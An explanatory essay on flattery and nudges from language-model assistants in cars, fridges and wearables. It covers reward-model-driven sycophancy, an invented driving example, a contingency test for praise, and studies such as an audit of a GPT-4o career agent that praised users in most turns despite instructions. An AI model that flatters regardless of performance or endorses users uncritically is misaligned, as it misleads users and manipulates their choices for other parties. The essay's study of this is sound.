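# Flattery and Behavioural Nudges from AI in Household Devices

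## The devices, their praise and the parties behind it

An embedded assistant is software that speaks or writes to people through a car, an appliance, a speaker or a health device, and can read the device's sensors. A fridge that lists its contents or a watch that congratulates its wearer after a run may have one. Newer assistants run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, so people can talk to them in ordinary sentences rather than fixed commands.

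An assistant of this kind can praise its user while suggesting an action, such as walking another kilometre or buying an upgrade. Such a suggestion is often a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Flattery is praise given for its effect on the hearer, regardless of whether the hearer deserves it. A flattering nudge combines flattery with a prompt towards a particular action. The action the device is meant to encourage is the target behaviour, and whoever chooses that action is the goal-setter. The goal-setter may be the user, the manufacturer or a company the user has never dealt with.

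### How an embedded assistant differs from a chatbot

A chatbot on a website works mostly from what its user types or uploads, while an embedded assistant also has sensor readings. Dnistran, in *GM's OnStar AI Assistant Debuts In The 2027 Cadillac Lyriq*, lists tyre pressure, charging status and projected range among the data available to the assistant that General Motors announced in October 2026. The health coach that Google sells to owners of its wearables uses fitness and sleep measurements, location, local weather and, in the United States, medical records if the user shares them. Such assistants can therefore comment on what a user did even if the user never mentioned it.

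Some embedded assistants also speak first. Renault advertises that reno, the talking avatar in some of its cars, suggests actions based on the driver's style or the road, and the driver only has to answer yes or no. In Renault's example, reno can propose switching from sport mode to eco mode on a quiet road to save fuel. Others mostly wait for the user to start them. A Google help page for Gemini in cars lists three ways for the driver to do this: saying a phrase, tapping the screen or pressing a button on the steering wheel.

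People use a chatbot for a while and then close it, but they wear a watch through the night and keep a fridge for a decade. Other people are usually within earshot of these devices too. Gemini is an optional upgrade in GM cars, and GM TechLink's *Gemini OTA Update for Google built-in* lists a connection to OnStar, GM's connected-car service, and a sign-in to Google's app store among the conditions for using it. One person signs in and opts in, but everybody in the car hears the result, including any children, who have not agreed to it. On its help page, Google warns that its content filters are imperfect and that anyone who uses Gemini with children in the car does so at their own risk.

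### What the assistants can do in late 2026

In April 2026, Google began adding Gemini to cars with its built-in software, starting with English speakers in the United States. Agnihotri (2026), in *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*, describes drivers asking it for a restaurant along the route, a summary of new text messages, the battery level on arrival or an explanation from the owner's manual. It also responds to remarks, turning on the heater and defroster when a driver says the car is foggy and freezing. GM (2026) counted about 4 million of its American vehicles as eligible. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Google brings Gemini Personal Intelligence to Android Auto* that Google extended its Personal Intelligence feature in October to Android Auto, which puts a phone's apps on the car's screen. Cars with Google's software built in are due to get the feature in the following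 months.

GM is also building its own assistant, which it will deliver by software update, first to an electric Cadillac. It wants the assistant to use more of the car's data. According to The Next Web's *GM is building its own in-vehicle AI assistant*, Gemini cannot access much of what the car records, whereas GM's system will use the vehicle's mechanical state and the owner's preferences and driving patterns. GM's product director for voice and AI called that data "proprietary to GM". BMW instead built its assistant on Amazon's technology. BMW Group's *A Milestone for Human-Vehicle Interaction* set the launch in the iX3 for the second half of 2026 in Germany and the United States, with the option of linking the assistant to an Amazon account. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *SK Telecom introduces in-car AI agent in new Renault Filante* describes an agent in South Korea that analyses driver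 behaviour and road conditions as they change.

Samsung's Family Hub refrigerators now have a camera system, built with Gemini, that recognises fresh produce and branded packets, but nothing in the freezer (Samsung, 2026). The fridge infers from patterns of use when a household is running low on something it eats often, and sends an unprompted alert to a phone. It can also recognise household members by voice and show each their own calendar, news and sleep summary, but only if they have registered an account and accepted the terms of Bixby, Samsung's voice assistant. Each device holds at most six accounts. In September, Samsung extended the food recognition to older fridges in more countries and brought a more conversational Bixby to some washers and dryers (Samsung, 2026).

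Praise is most explicit in wearables. Apple (2025) introduced Workout Buddy, an Apple Watch feature that turns a wearer's workout data and fitness history into spoken motivation. BikeRadar's *Your Apple Watch will now speak to you through your workout* gives examples, including "Way to go on your run this morning" and an announcement of a new weekly distance record. In *Introducing the new personal health coach powered by Gemini*, a pitch to employers and health plans, Google promised that its coach "celebrates achievements to keep users motivated". Its later launch announcement promised "timely insights and nudges". Google's and BMW's announcements of car assistants cover routes, music, climate and general knowledge, but mention no compliments to the driver.

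### An invented drive home

The following example is invented, numbers included. It joins a watch's style of praise to a car's data.

Dana drives 20 kilometres home from work in a car that she shares with her partner, Sam. The insurance is in Dana's name and costs less if the car's record shows careful driving. That record comes from telematics, in which a car or phone records and transmits driving data such as speed and braking. An accelerometer measures how sharply the car slows, and the software logs a "hard brake" whenever the car loses speed faster than 3 metres per second squared, or about 11 kilometres per hour each second. The log matters to Dana because it can affect her safety, privacy and premium. The insurer wants it because it may help predict claims. The carmaker holds the data and can use it for repairs or design, or sell it. The log also matters to Sam, because it covers the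 car whoever is driving.

The software then computes a score, starting at 100 and subtracting 6 points for each hard brake. Dana braked hard twice, so she gets 88. If the engineers had set the threshold for a hard brake at 2.5 instead of 3, the same drive would have contained five hard brakes and scored 70. Dana braked once for a dog that ran into the road, and the formula subtracts the same 6 points for that as for a late stop at a red light. She would like a score that makes allowance for such emergencies. The insurer would like the score that tracks claims most closely, and the carmaker may prefer a generous one, because people with higher scores enjoy their cars more.

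As Dana parks, the car says, "Lovely smooth drive, Dana. You're one of the best on the road." She may enjoy this, and may learn from it that the system measures smoothness. The carmaker gains if she grows fond of the assistant and renews the subscription that pays for it, and the insurer gains if she brakes more gently tomorrow. Sam, in the passenger seat, scored 70 on Monday and got no compliment.

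The assistant then asks, "Shall we take the ring road tomorrow?" The suggestion may be for Dana's benefit, because the ring road is quicker or has fewer junctions at which to brake hard. Fewer junctions might also mean fewer claims for the insurer. A coffee chain with a branch at the exit may have paid for the detour, or the carmaker may run chargers there. Sam may simply get dinner ten minutes later. The friendly wording fits all these explanations and wouldn't help Dana choose between them.

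The car sends the trip, the score and Dana's answer overnight. The insurer can use them to reprice her policy. The carmaker finds out whether that wording worked and can try another. If there was an advertiser, it will want to know whether she stopped for coffee. Sam's drives are in the same file, but Sam may never see it because the policy is Dana's.

Several parts of this story have real counterparts. Reno already makes suggestions based on driving style. Fox Business' *GM plans 'eyes-off' driving, AI and other high-tech features for vehicles* lists "optimized route planning" among the functions GM plans for its assistant, and CBT News' *GM to develop AI assistant to deliver deeper vehicle integration* says the assistant will use telematics.

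There are more interested parties than those in the example. CBT News, which writes for car dealers, says the assistant gives dealers a selling point and may help them keep customers. The firms that supply the language model are also involved, such as Google for Samsung's fridges and Amazon for BMW's cars. Google aims its pitch at employers and health plans, and describes getting people to engage with wellbeing programmes as a persistent challenge for both. Relatives can also be a party, as Samsung (2026) has strengthened a service that helps users look after parents who live apart from them. Samsung also plans to expand into areas including "insurance-based care".

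### Three kinds of goal

These parties matter most when one of them chooses the target behaviour. A user-set goal is one that the device's user chooses. Google's health coach starts with a conversation in which users describe their goals, routines, equipment and injuries, and they can change the goals later by telling it. The coach still chooses the daily steps towards those goals, based on the user's progress, readiness for exercise and the weather.

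When an insurer sets the goal, it decides what counts as good behaviour, such as gentle braking or not driving late at night, and usually attaches money to it. Some car insurers already run coaching programmes based on telematics data. A health plan or an employer that supplies a coaching app is in much the same position, since it has its own reasons for wanting people to sleep more or walk further.

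Advertisers or manufacturers set the remaining kind of goal. They might want the driver to stop at a sponsor's café, take out a subscription or buy another car of the same make. GM, for instance, will include its assistant in the OnStar subscription, and several carmakers plan to sell through the dashboard.

This classification is based on who chose the goal, which can differ from who benefits. When reno proposes eco mode, the goal is manufacturer-set because Renault chose the target behaviour, but it may still suit the driver, who saves fuel. A user-set goal can also serve a company's business. A runner who asks Google's coach for help with a first 10 kilometres has set that goal alone, but the coach comes with a $9.99 monthly subscription that Google would like the runner to renew. Google has pledged not to use Fitbit users' health and wellness data for Google Ads, which keeps one outside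 party away from the data but doesn't reduce Google's interest in the renewal.

### Why language models tend to praise

A goal-setter who wants an assistant that praises its users starts with an advantage, because language models lean towards praise anyway. Much of this comes from training on people's ratings. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer shows people pairs of answers to the same question, asks which they prefer, and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. In the usual formula, the gap between two answers' reward scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first over the second. If raters choose the answer with more praise 55 times in 100 when the two are otherwise equal, the odds are 55 to 45, and the extra praise adds about 0.2 points of reward. This bonus is small, but it is available in almost every conversation,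 and the developer then adjusts the language model over many rounds to make its answers score higher. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a fixed habit of the model, even if nobody at the company asked for it. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the wider tendency to agree with, validate or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

A company can also instruct a model to be warm. Developers place text called system instructions ahead of each conversation, where users normally never see it. They might use it to tell the model to sound like a cheerful coach and to open with something good in the day's data. *How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) explains that Google tested its model against consumers' health and wellness needs and used the results to inform the coach's system instructions, but it does not quote those instructions. Apple designed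 the voice itself to sound warm. According to TechRadar's *'This feature is just getting started'*, Workout Buddy copies the speech patterns of the 28 trainers in Apple's exercise videos, while the software composes new wording each time. System instructions are much easier to change than training. A carmaker that wants a warmer or cooler assistant can rewrite a paragraph of text and change how the assistant speaks in every connected car it has already sold.

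## When praise counts as flattery

Flattery is praise given for its effect, whether or not it is deserved, so false praise isn't always flattery. A driving instructor who sincerely overrates a pupil is only mistaken. True praise can also be flattery, though the reason is harder to see.

*Flattery* (Eylon and Heyd, 2008) describes a typical act of flattery as excessive praise meant to win the hearer's favour. Praise can be excessive because of its setting as well as its wording. A host may list a speaker's degrees and awards before a public lecture, but the same list at a private dinner would be flattery. On Eylon and Heyd's account, a flatterer who gives a true compliment would have given a false one just as readily if it had been more useful. The hearer therefore can't learn anything from the compliment, even if it is true and the flatterer is a good judge.

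Eylon and Heyd contrast flattery with bribery. A hundred gold coins keep their value whatever the briber wanted, but a compliment is worthless as a compliment if the speaker gave it only to gain something. A discount on car insurance, like the coins, keeps its value whatever the insurer's motive. But when the car in the invented example told Dana "You're one of the best on the road", the compliment was worth something to her only if the car would not have said it after a bad drive.

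### Flattery and its neighbours

Dana's car could say several other pleasant things without flattering her. "Two hard brakes today, down from five yesterday" is accurate positive feedback, because what the car says depends on the record. "You can get it down to one tomorrow" is encouragement, which can reasonably follow a bad drive because it is about what she might do. "Welcome back, Dana" is politeness, which Eylon and Heyd treat as a convention that nobody judges by its truth. The car could also be tactful and not mention the hard brakes while Sam is in the passenger seat. Tact differs from flattery in that the speaker leaves something out to spare the hearer embarrassment, rather than adding something for the speaker's own gain.

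Ingratiation is a wider category than flattery. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define it as managing impressions to become more attractive to people with power or influence. Someone can do that by agreeing conspicuously, without any praise. Sycophancy in AI models also includes more than flattery, such as agreeing with users and validating their feelings. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic praise from sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim even though it gives the right answer when asked neutrally. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people rate chatbot conversations and arrived at an eight-item scale. Only one item covers excessive flattery, and it belongs to a group about eagerness to please, which is distinct from uncritical agreement and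 from excitement.

A device that never praised anyone would avoid flattery, but it would also withhold something useful. About 1,900 years ago, the Greek writer Plutarch warned against flatterers who don't seem to flatter in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*, an essay on telling a flatterer from a friend. But he also thought that well-timed praise belongs to friendship as much as criticism does. In his view, people accept blame more easily from someone who is glad to praise, because they believe that person blames only when necessary.

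Plutarch also repeats a remark by the philosopher Carneades that the sons of kings learn nothing properly except riding. Their teachers praise them and their wrestling opponents let them win, but a horse doesn't know who is a prince and throws anyone who rides badly. A car's accelerometer is like the horse because it applies the same hard-braking threshold to every driver, while the language model that turns its readings into compliments is more like the teachers.

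### Whether a device can flatter

A car doesn't want anyone's favour, so it is unclear whether it can flatter. One answer is that the intention must be the designer's. In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) argue that a sycophant by definition acts for social or strategic reasons, which language models don't have. They call the models "complacent" and reserve "sycophantic" for developers, product designers and executives. Well-meaning developers may produce a complacent model by accident, while others may exploit its complacency to keep users comfortable and coming back. On this view, Dana's car can flatter her only in the sense that a company uses it to flatter her. An advantage of this view is that it places blame on people who can change how the model behaves.

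However, the designer's intention is a poor guide for the person hearing the praise. Suppose one carmaker instructs its assistant to compliment drivers before every offer, and another buys a model that learned to do the same because raters liked praise. Dana could hear the same sentence in both cars and have equally little reason to believe it. She can't check what either company intended, and several companies may be involved. Germani and Spitale themselves describe responsibility for a model's behaviour as spread across developers, platform owners, deployers and regulators.

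The other answer depends on how the praise functions. On this view, a device flatters if it praises people because they like the praise or act on it, and would praise them whether or not they had performed well. Eylon and Heyd offer some support for this. Besides the manipulative flatterer, who wants a particular benefit, they describe an obsequious one who craves attention and is partly unaware of his own motives. His compliments are just as unreliable, so even human flattery does not need a conscious plan. He still has motives, though, which limits the comparison with a machine.

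A broken sensor poses a problem for the functional answer. If a faulty accelerometer leads a car to praise trips at random, the praise is uninformative, but few people would call it flattery. Flattery results from training, instructions or product tests that favoured pleasing words, not from a fault. A record of trips and compliments can show that praise is uninformative, but showing that it is flattery also requires some knowledge of the device's history.

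The functional definition of flattery is better for a driver deciding whether to believe a compliment. By that definition, a device can flatter without anyone having planned it, though how much its makers deserve blame still depends on what they knew and wanted.

### A test of contingency

Eylon and Heyd warn that a careful flatterer may be impossible to detect. With a person, we can often only guess whether the same compliment would have followed a poor performance. A device may leave a record of hundreds of trips, so we can count. The contingency of praise is how much likelier the device is to praise good performance than poor performance:

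contingency = P(praise given target met) − P(praise given target missed)

Here P means probability, and the score runs from −1 to 1. At zero, praise is equally likely after good and bad performance. A negative score means praise is more likely after bad performance, as it might be if the device were consoling people. The likelihood ratio, which divides the two probabilities instead of subtracting them, shows how much a compliment should change the hearer's belief about the performance.

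Compare two invented cars, one selective and one indiscriminate, over 100 good trips and 100 bad ones:

| | Selective car | Indiscriminate car |
|---|---|---|
| Good trips praised | 90 | 60 |
| Bad trips praised | 10 | 55 |
| Contingency | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio of praise | 9 | 1.09 |
| Share of praised trips that were good | 90% | 52% |

Before hearing anything, a driver should put the chance that a trip was good at 50%. Praise from the selective car raises that to 90%. The indiscriminate car praises 115 trips, of which 60 were good, so its praise raises the chance only to 52%. The driver also learns from the selective car's silence, because 90 of the 100 trips it doesn't praise were bad.

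Contingency and likelihood ratio can give conflicting results. A car that praises 10% of good trips and 1% of bad ones has a contingency of 0.09, which is low, but a likelihood ratio of 10. Its praise is good evidence that a trip went well, although the absence of praise reveals little. A low contingency therefore suggests flattery mainly when the device praises often.

The result also depends on the choice of target. A car that says "Great choice!" after 90% of stops at a sponsor's café and 10% of refusals scores 0.8 if the target is whether the driver stopped, but she already knows that. The target should be the quality being praised, which here is whether the choice was good. Plutarch describes a related trick, in which the flatterer imitates frankness by scolding people about trifles and ignoring their serious faults. He compares this to a trainer who lets an athlete get drunk but is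 strict about his oil flask. A car that repeatedly warns about tyre pressure but never mentions speeding could score well on tyres while flattering its driver about safety.

Contingency also doesn't account for the strength of the praise, so "nice drive" and "you're one of the best on the road" count the same. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured strength by scoring each sentence of praise in a model's answer and adding up the scores. They then estimated how much praise the user had earned, based on the quality of the contribution minus what one would expect from that person, and counted anything above that amount as excess. They sorted answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 into ten groups by earned praise. From the lowest group to the highest, average earned praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but the average praise given rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

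The 200-fold figure depends on a curve that the researchers fitted to their own judgements of what was excessive. Two experienced schoolteachers, judging answers independently, agreed with the researchers only moderately. The small variation in the praise itself doesn't depend on that curve. Excessive praise was also much more common where standards were vague. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of answers about moral reasoning and 0.3% of answers about chemistry. If devices follow the same pattern, a compliment on a driver's count of hard brakes deserves more trust than one on someone's plans for a healthier life.

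### An audit of a reflection agent

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) audited conversations about future plans between 185 young adults and a career-reflection agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper came out in September 2026 for a 2027 conference. The agent was not a household device, but its job, like a health coach's, was to discuss goals and get people to commit to steps.

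The conversations came from a randomised trial that ran twice in 2025, first with students and then with a national sample of Americans. Some participants reflected on their careers by talking to the agent, while the others answered nearly the same questions in a plain survey. Over four days, they chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. People who talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful. For the audit, researchers looked for the reason in all 17,930 messages between participants and the agent. Two people coded a sample, and language models that had matched the human coders labelled the rest.

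Both versions of the agent's instructions restricted praise. The first told it not to overdo positive feedback, and the second told it not to "be overly agreeable or automatically validate everything the user says." The agent still praised or reassured participants in 84% of its turns in the first study and 52% in the second. The stronger wording may have helped reduce praise, but the participants also differed between the studies. The researchers counted brief openers such as "Great" as praise, and these made up about 40% of the cases they checked by hand. Without these openers, the agent in the second study still praised people in roughly a third of its turns.

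The second study's figures allow a rough contingency test, with commitment as the target. Praise followed 67% of the turns in which participants committed to something, and between 48% and 57% of every other kind of turn, including barriers, changes of plan and answers of under ten words. The difference between these rates gives a contingency of 0.10 to 0.19, and their ratio gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 to 1.4. These values are closer to those of the indiscriminate car than to those of the selective one.

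The praise varied little and was most frequent when participants settled on something, which was the programme's goal. Participants would presumably have liked to know whether their plans were good, but nobody could calculate how much the praise depended on their quality because, as Nepal and colleagues point out, there is no objective way to score the merit of a stranger's career choice.

The agent also affirmed participants 42 times as often as it challenged them after they had taken a position. This ratio is weaker evidence of flattery than a test of whether praise depends on what the person did. An accurate car would praise a driver 42 times as often as it criticised her if 42 of every 43 trips were good. It matters more that the agent challenged participants in only 1.2% of its turns, even though the second set of instructions asked for gently challenging questions. More than half of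 the participants were never challenged, although the two human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge.

Whether this praise counts as flattery depends on whether it is judged by the designers' intention or by its function. The research team had told the agent not to flatter, so judged by intention, they were not flattering anyone. Judged by function, the agent probably did flatter people, given that its praise depended little on what they said and that training on human ratings readily produces such a habit.

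Even so, the audit found no sign that the praise did harm. Some participants received it in 24% of the agent's turns and others in 73%, and those praised more often fared no worse on any outcome. But everybody received some praise, so the study can't show what effect an agent without it would have had. Asking people to decide was the only behaviour associated with a worse outcome. Participants who were asked more often ended with more doubt about their careers, though the agent also asked again when people were undecided. The agent included praise in the same turn as 45% of these requests, which made those requests flattering nudges if the praise was flattery.

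### Four hard cases

Praise can be true and still serve mainly to prepare the hearer for a request. A car might praise 90% of good trips when it is about to offer a subscription, 30% of good trips when it has nothing to sell, and 5% of bad trips. If it makes an offer after half of the good trips, it praises 60% of good trips overall, and the contingency of its praise on driving is a respectable 0.55. Among good trips alone, however, an offer raises the chance of praise by 0.60. Dana can believe that she drove well, but the car told her so largely because it had something to sell. By Eylon and Heyd's standard this is flattery, and a test based only on driving would miss it. Nepal and colleagues recommend that an agent never praise an option in the same turn in which it asks someone to choose.

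Generous praise for a beginner is often accurate, because the fair standard for a beginner is lower. In one example, Vennemeyer and colleagues consider a model's congratulations warranted when a five-year-old solves a simple sum, but consider similar praise excessive for an engineer. A learner driver who usually scores 50 and today scores 70 has earned "your best drive yet", but not "one of the best on the road". A manufacturer might choose the second phrase because it keeps learners practising. That would still be flattery, and whether the kind motive excuses it is a separate question. Vennemeyer and colleagues accept that systems for children may reasonably offer more encouragement than systems for experts.

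A "Top driver" badge that everyone receives has a contingency of zero, since good and bad drivers are equally likely to get it. A "Completed 100 trips" badge that goes to everyone who has completed them is perfectly contingent on what it claims. Eylon and Heyd discuss the eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville's principle that praise arouses less suspicion the more people it is addressed to. Mandeville thought that lawgivers had used flattery of humanity in general to make people behave morally. Eylon and Heyd reply that this loses the core of the concept of flattery, because a flatterer normally addresses a particular person. If a badge carries the driver's name, the company can issue it to everyone and each driver can still receive it as a personal compliment.

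Finally, a user may switch the praise on. The grading instructions in *EUDAIMONIA*, a 2026 set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI, exclude flattery that the user explicitly requested, for instance by asking for a "hype person". This fits Eylon and Heyd's view that flattery normally works only if the hearer takes it for an honest compliment. Someone who has chosen a cheerleading mode knows why the device is complimenting them and may simply enjoy it. But the choice covers only what the user understood it to cover. Asking for a cheerful voice doesn't mean Dana asked the car to misreport her braking, and if the manufacturer turned the mode on by default, she made no request at all. Sam, who also drives the car, may hear the same compliments without knowing that the setting exists.

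## What flattery does to trust in a machine

Dana's car could flatter her without influencing what she does. If "You're one of the best on the road" makes her more likely to take the ring road, the compliment must first change something in her, such as her mood or her opinion of the car. There are five main candidates for that change, and each would produce different results in an experiment.

### Five routes from compliment to compliance

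The compliment may put Dana in a better mood, and people in good moods may agree to more. If so, praised people should report feeling better than unpraised people and be more willing to agree to anybody's request, including Sam's. The effect should fade as the mood does, so a suggestion the car makes the next morning would gain little from the compliment.

Alternatively, Dana may like or trust the car more. If so, people who are praised should rate the device more highly and comply more with its requests, but not with those of other devices. The effect could also last until the next morning. Liking and trust need not rise together, since Dana could grow fond of the car and still doubt its directions.

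She may also feel that she owes the car something. *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested whether people return favours to computers. In the experiment, 76 people used a computer to find information, which turned out to be either very useful or mediocre. A computer then asked each person to compare colours on the screen, supposedly to help it build a palette. People who had received very useful information made 11.0 comparisons on average if the request came from the same computer, but only 5.9 if it came from an identical one that had not helped them. Both groups had received the same help, so gratitude in general can't explain the gap. Liking for the helpful computer might, so a stricter test would check whether the extra effort stops once people have repaid the favour. The favour was useful information, and people may not feel indebted for a compliment.

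Another possibility is that Dana wants to live up to the description. Praise for smooth driving would then lead her to brake more gently, but would not make her more likely to stop for coffee. She would also have to believe the praise. *The Negative Effects of Praise and Flattery* (Prook, Janssen and Gualeni, 2015) mentions that praise can imply a demand for continued good performance, but lists this as one reason why praise may harm skilled performance. Praise could also reduce her motivation, because a driver who believes she is already among the best has less reason to improve.

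Finally, a compliment may weaken reactance, the urge to resist perceived pressure on one's freedom to choose. People who have been praised should then report less irritation and look less hard for flaws in what the device tells them. The effect should be greatest for pushy requests, because a suggestion that doesn't feel like pressure provokes no reactance.

Each route has two links, and its contribution is roughly their product:

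effect of the route = a × b

A compliment can make a person more likely to agree to a request by changing their state, such as their trust or liking. The size of this effect is how much the compliment changes that state, multiplied by how much the change affects the chance of agreeing. Suppose praise raises liking by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and each extra point raises the chance of agreeing by 4 percentage points. Praise then adds 2 percentage points through liking. If either link is zero, this route adds nothing. Experiments on trust and liking mostly measure the first link, so they can't establish whether praised users do what the device asks.

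### A computer that praised at random

In the best-known early experiment on machine flattery, Fogg and Nass (1997, *Silicon sycophants*) had 41 people work with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. Miura and Nittono later reused the task and describe it in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. The player thought of an animal and answered yes-or-no questions while the computer tried to guess it. After a wrong guess, the player typed a new question to help the computer do better next time, and the computer might then praise that question.

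The researchers told one group that the computer's praise was based on what they had typed, and told another, the flattery group, that it was not. The flattery group still reported feeling better than people who got generic feedback, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the computer. People who believed the praise was sincere responded in much the same way.

That last result is weak evidence that flattery works as well as sincere praise. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 14 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two such groups is roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Sincere praise could have worked noticeably better without the experiment detecting it. Flattery's advantage over generic feedback is the more important finding, but it also comes from a small sample.

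Later experiments on flattery only partly agree. *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction* (Johnson and Gardner, 2005) summarises a 2004 follow-up in which only people with a lot of computer experience responded to a computer's flattery as people respond to human flattery. They felt better, tended to believe the computer and judged its performance more favourably. Most people expect the opposite, that experienced users will see a computer as just a tool. According to Miura and Nittono, however, even the experienced users didn't like the computer more for flattering them.

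Miura and Nittono's version of the animal game added a computer that criticised the players. They told everyone that the feedback was random and analysed the answers of 50 students. Praise made players calmer, with an average of 8.6 on a scale from 3 to 12, against 7.3 for those who got no comments. It didn't raise their self-esteem or make them like the computer more. Players rated the praising computer 4.61 out of 7 for friendliness, the silent one 4.58 and the critical one 3.69. The computer guessed the right animal only about once in 24 attempts, which may have limited how much players admired it.

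In an earlier quiz experiment with 72 students, Miura and Nittono found that praise could lower people's opinion of a computer. Players gave the praising computer lower marks than the silent one for traits such as responsibility and good sense. Some said the comments were hard to believe or made them angry, and the researchers suspected that players had taken the praise as sarcasm.

Prook and colleagues tested spoken praise, which is closer to what a car or a speaker produces. In their study, 42 people played a game about running an airport, and half of them heard a synthetic voice say things like "Amazing!" and "Very smart!" about every 15 seconds. An experimenter secretly triggered the voice just after the player did something. Neither mood nor ratings of the game differed significantly between the groups, and none of the players realised that anybody had added the praise. Players may have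 treated the voice as background noise in an already noisy game, so this doesn't rule out an effect from a car that addresses its driver by name.

Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004), in *Criticism or Praise?*, found that people who received text criticism from a computer reported more motivation and a higher opinion of their own ability, and thought the computer was more intelligent. A device that praises everything may therefore be pleasant to use but lose some of its authority.

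### Whether people still treat computers socially

Fogg and Nass's work is part of Computers Are Social Actors, the theory that people automatically apply human social rules to machines. Its founders argued that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so people should do this regardless of their experience with computers.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated one of the theory's founding experiments as exactly as possible. In the original, people gave a computer tutor better marks when the tutor itself asked for the evaluation (5.6 on average) than when an identical computer in another room asked (4.5), as if they were being polite to the tutor. The repeat used 132 people instead of about 20, and both averages were 5.7.

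This study tested politeness rather than flattery, so it doesn't directly refute *Silicon sycophants*. Heyselaar also points out that people who are used to cloud services may have assumed the two computers shared their data, and so been polite to both. Her preferred explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s, a computer that commented on someone's work was a surprise, and people may respond socially to a technology only while it is new.

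Other papers draw a narrower conclusion. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats the theory's core assumption as still valid, though it may have limits for desktop computers. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) argues that people now need stronger cues than a plain text box before they respond socially, and that the useful question is which designs provide them. An assistant with a voice, a name and a memory of last week's drives offers many more cues than the computers of 1997, so people may plausibly respond to it socially, but the old experiments can't confirm that they do.

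### Compliments that people see through

Players in the animal game knew that the praise was random, but they had no reason to think that the computer wanted anything from them, whereas customers usually know that a seller wants something. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta's *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010) examined flattering messages from a shop that obviously wanted readers to buy from it. Readers discounted the compliments when they thought about them, so their considered opinion of the shop was less favourable than their immediate reaction. But the immediate reaction persisted alongside the considered opinion and had more influence on how they later responded to the shop.

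If household devices work the same way, asking Dana whether she trusts her car's compliments would miss part of their effect. She could sincerely answer no and still feel warmly towards the car the next time it makes a suggestion. Most research on machine flattery uses questionnaires that give people time to reflect, so it may understate how much flattery increases liking.

There is a partial parallel with language models. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), participants worked on a three-part task with a model that tended to agree with their beliefs. Among those who couldn't see the correct answers, 16 followed the model in every part, but 15 of them said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 blamed its tendency to agree with them. So people can rely on a model they say they distrust, though participants in an experiment may follow a tool simply because it is there. Some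 participants also blamed the special prompt the researchers had given them and expected the standard version of ChatGPT to be better, so their distrust didn't necessarily extend to language models in general.

### Endorsement, conviction and trust

The largest experiments on sycophancy and trust concern endorsement more than compliments. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models approved 49% more often than people did. They also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

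Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight turns. Those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

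Participants also preferred the models that endorsed them. In the experiments where participants knew they were dealing with AI, endorsement raised trust in the model's competence by 6 to 8% and trust in its integrity by 6 to 9%. People's stated likelihood of returning with similar questions rose by 13%. These effects are modest, and smaller than the 25% by which a single live conversation raised people's conviction that they were in the right.

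In one experiment, researchers gave participants the same replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, but endorsement shifted their judgement of the dispute just as much when they believed it came from AI. Stanford University (2026) reported that participants rated the endorsing and disapproving models as equally objective. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said that users know that models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

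The trust results are limited because nobody talked to a neutral model. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval because they found that people often took neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproval lowering trust rather than endorsement raising it. That would fit Miura and Nittono's animal game, where criticism made a computer less likeable than a silent one and praise made no difference. A car that scolds Dana might lose her goodwill, but a car that just reports her score might do as well as one that praises her.

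In the conviction results, participants who were told they had acted well became less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. This also fits poorly with the idea that people try to live up to praise. Endorsing past conduct is different from praising a skill, but both can suggest that no improvement is needed.

### When compliments and agreement meet

In *Sycophantic AI*, a warm, humanlike tone made no difference to how much endorsement shifted people's judgements. It did weaken the gain in trust in the model's integrity, but this result was only just statistically significant. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied compliments and agreement separately and found a similar pattern.

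They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with an agent running on GPT-4o. Every agent began with a balanced overview and then asked for the participant's opinion. Half of the agents then moved to the participant's side, stressing only the benefits to supporters and only the risks to sceptics, while the others kept giving both sides. Within each half, some agents paid compliments such as "That's an excellent point!" and others stayed neutral and professional. Participants then rated how authentic the agent seemed, with these averages on a seven-point scale:

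| | Agent moved to the user's side | Agent kept giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

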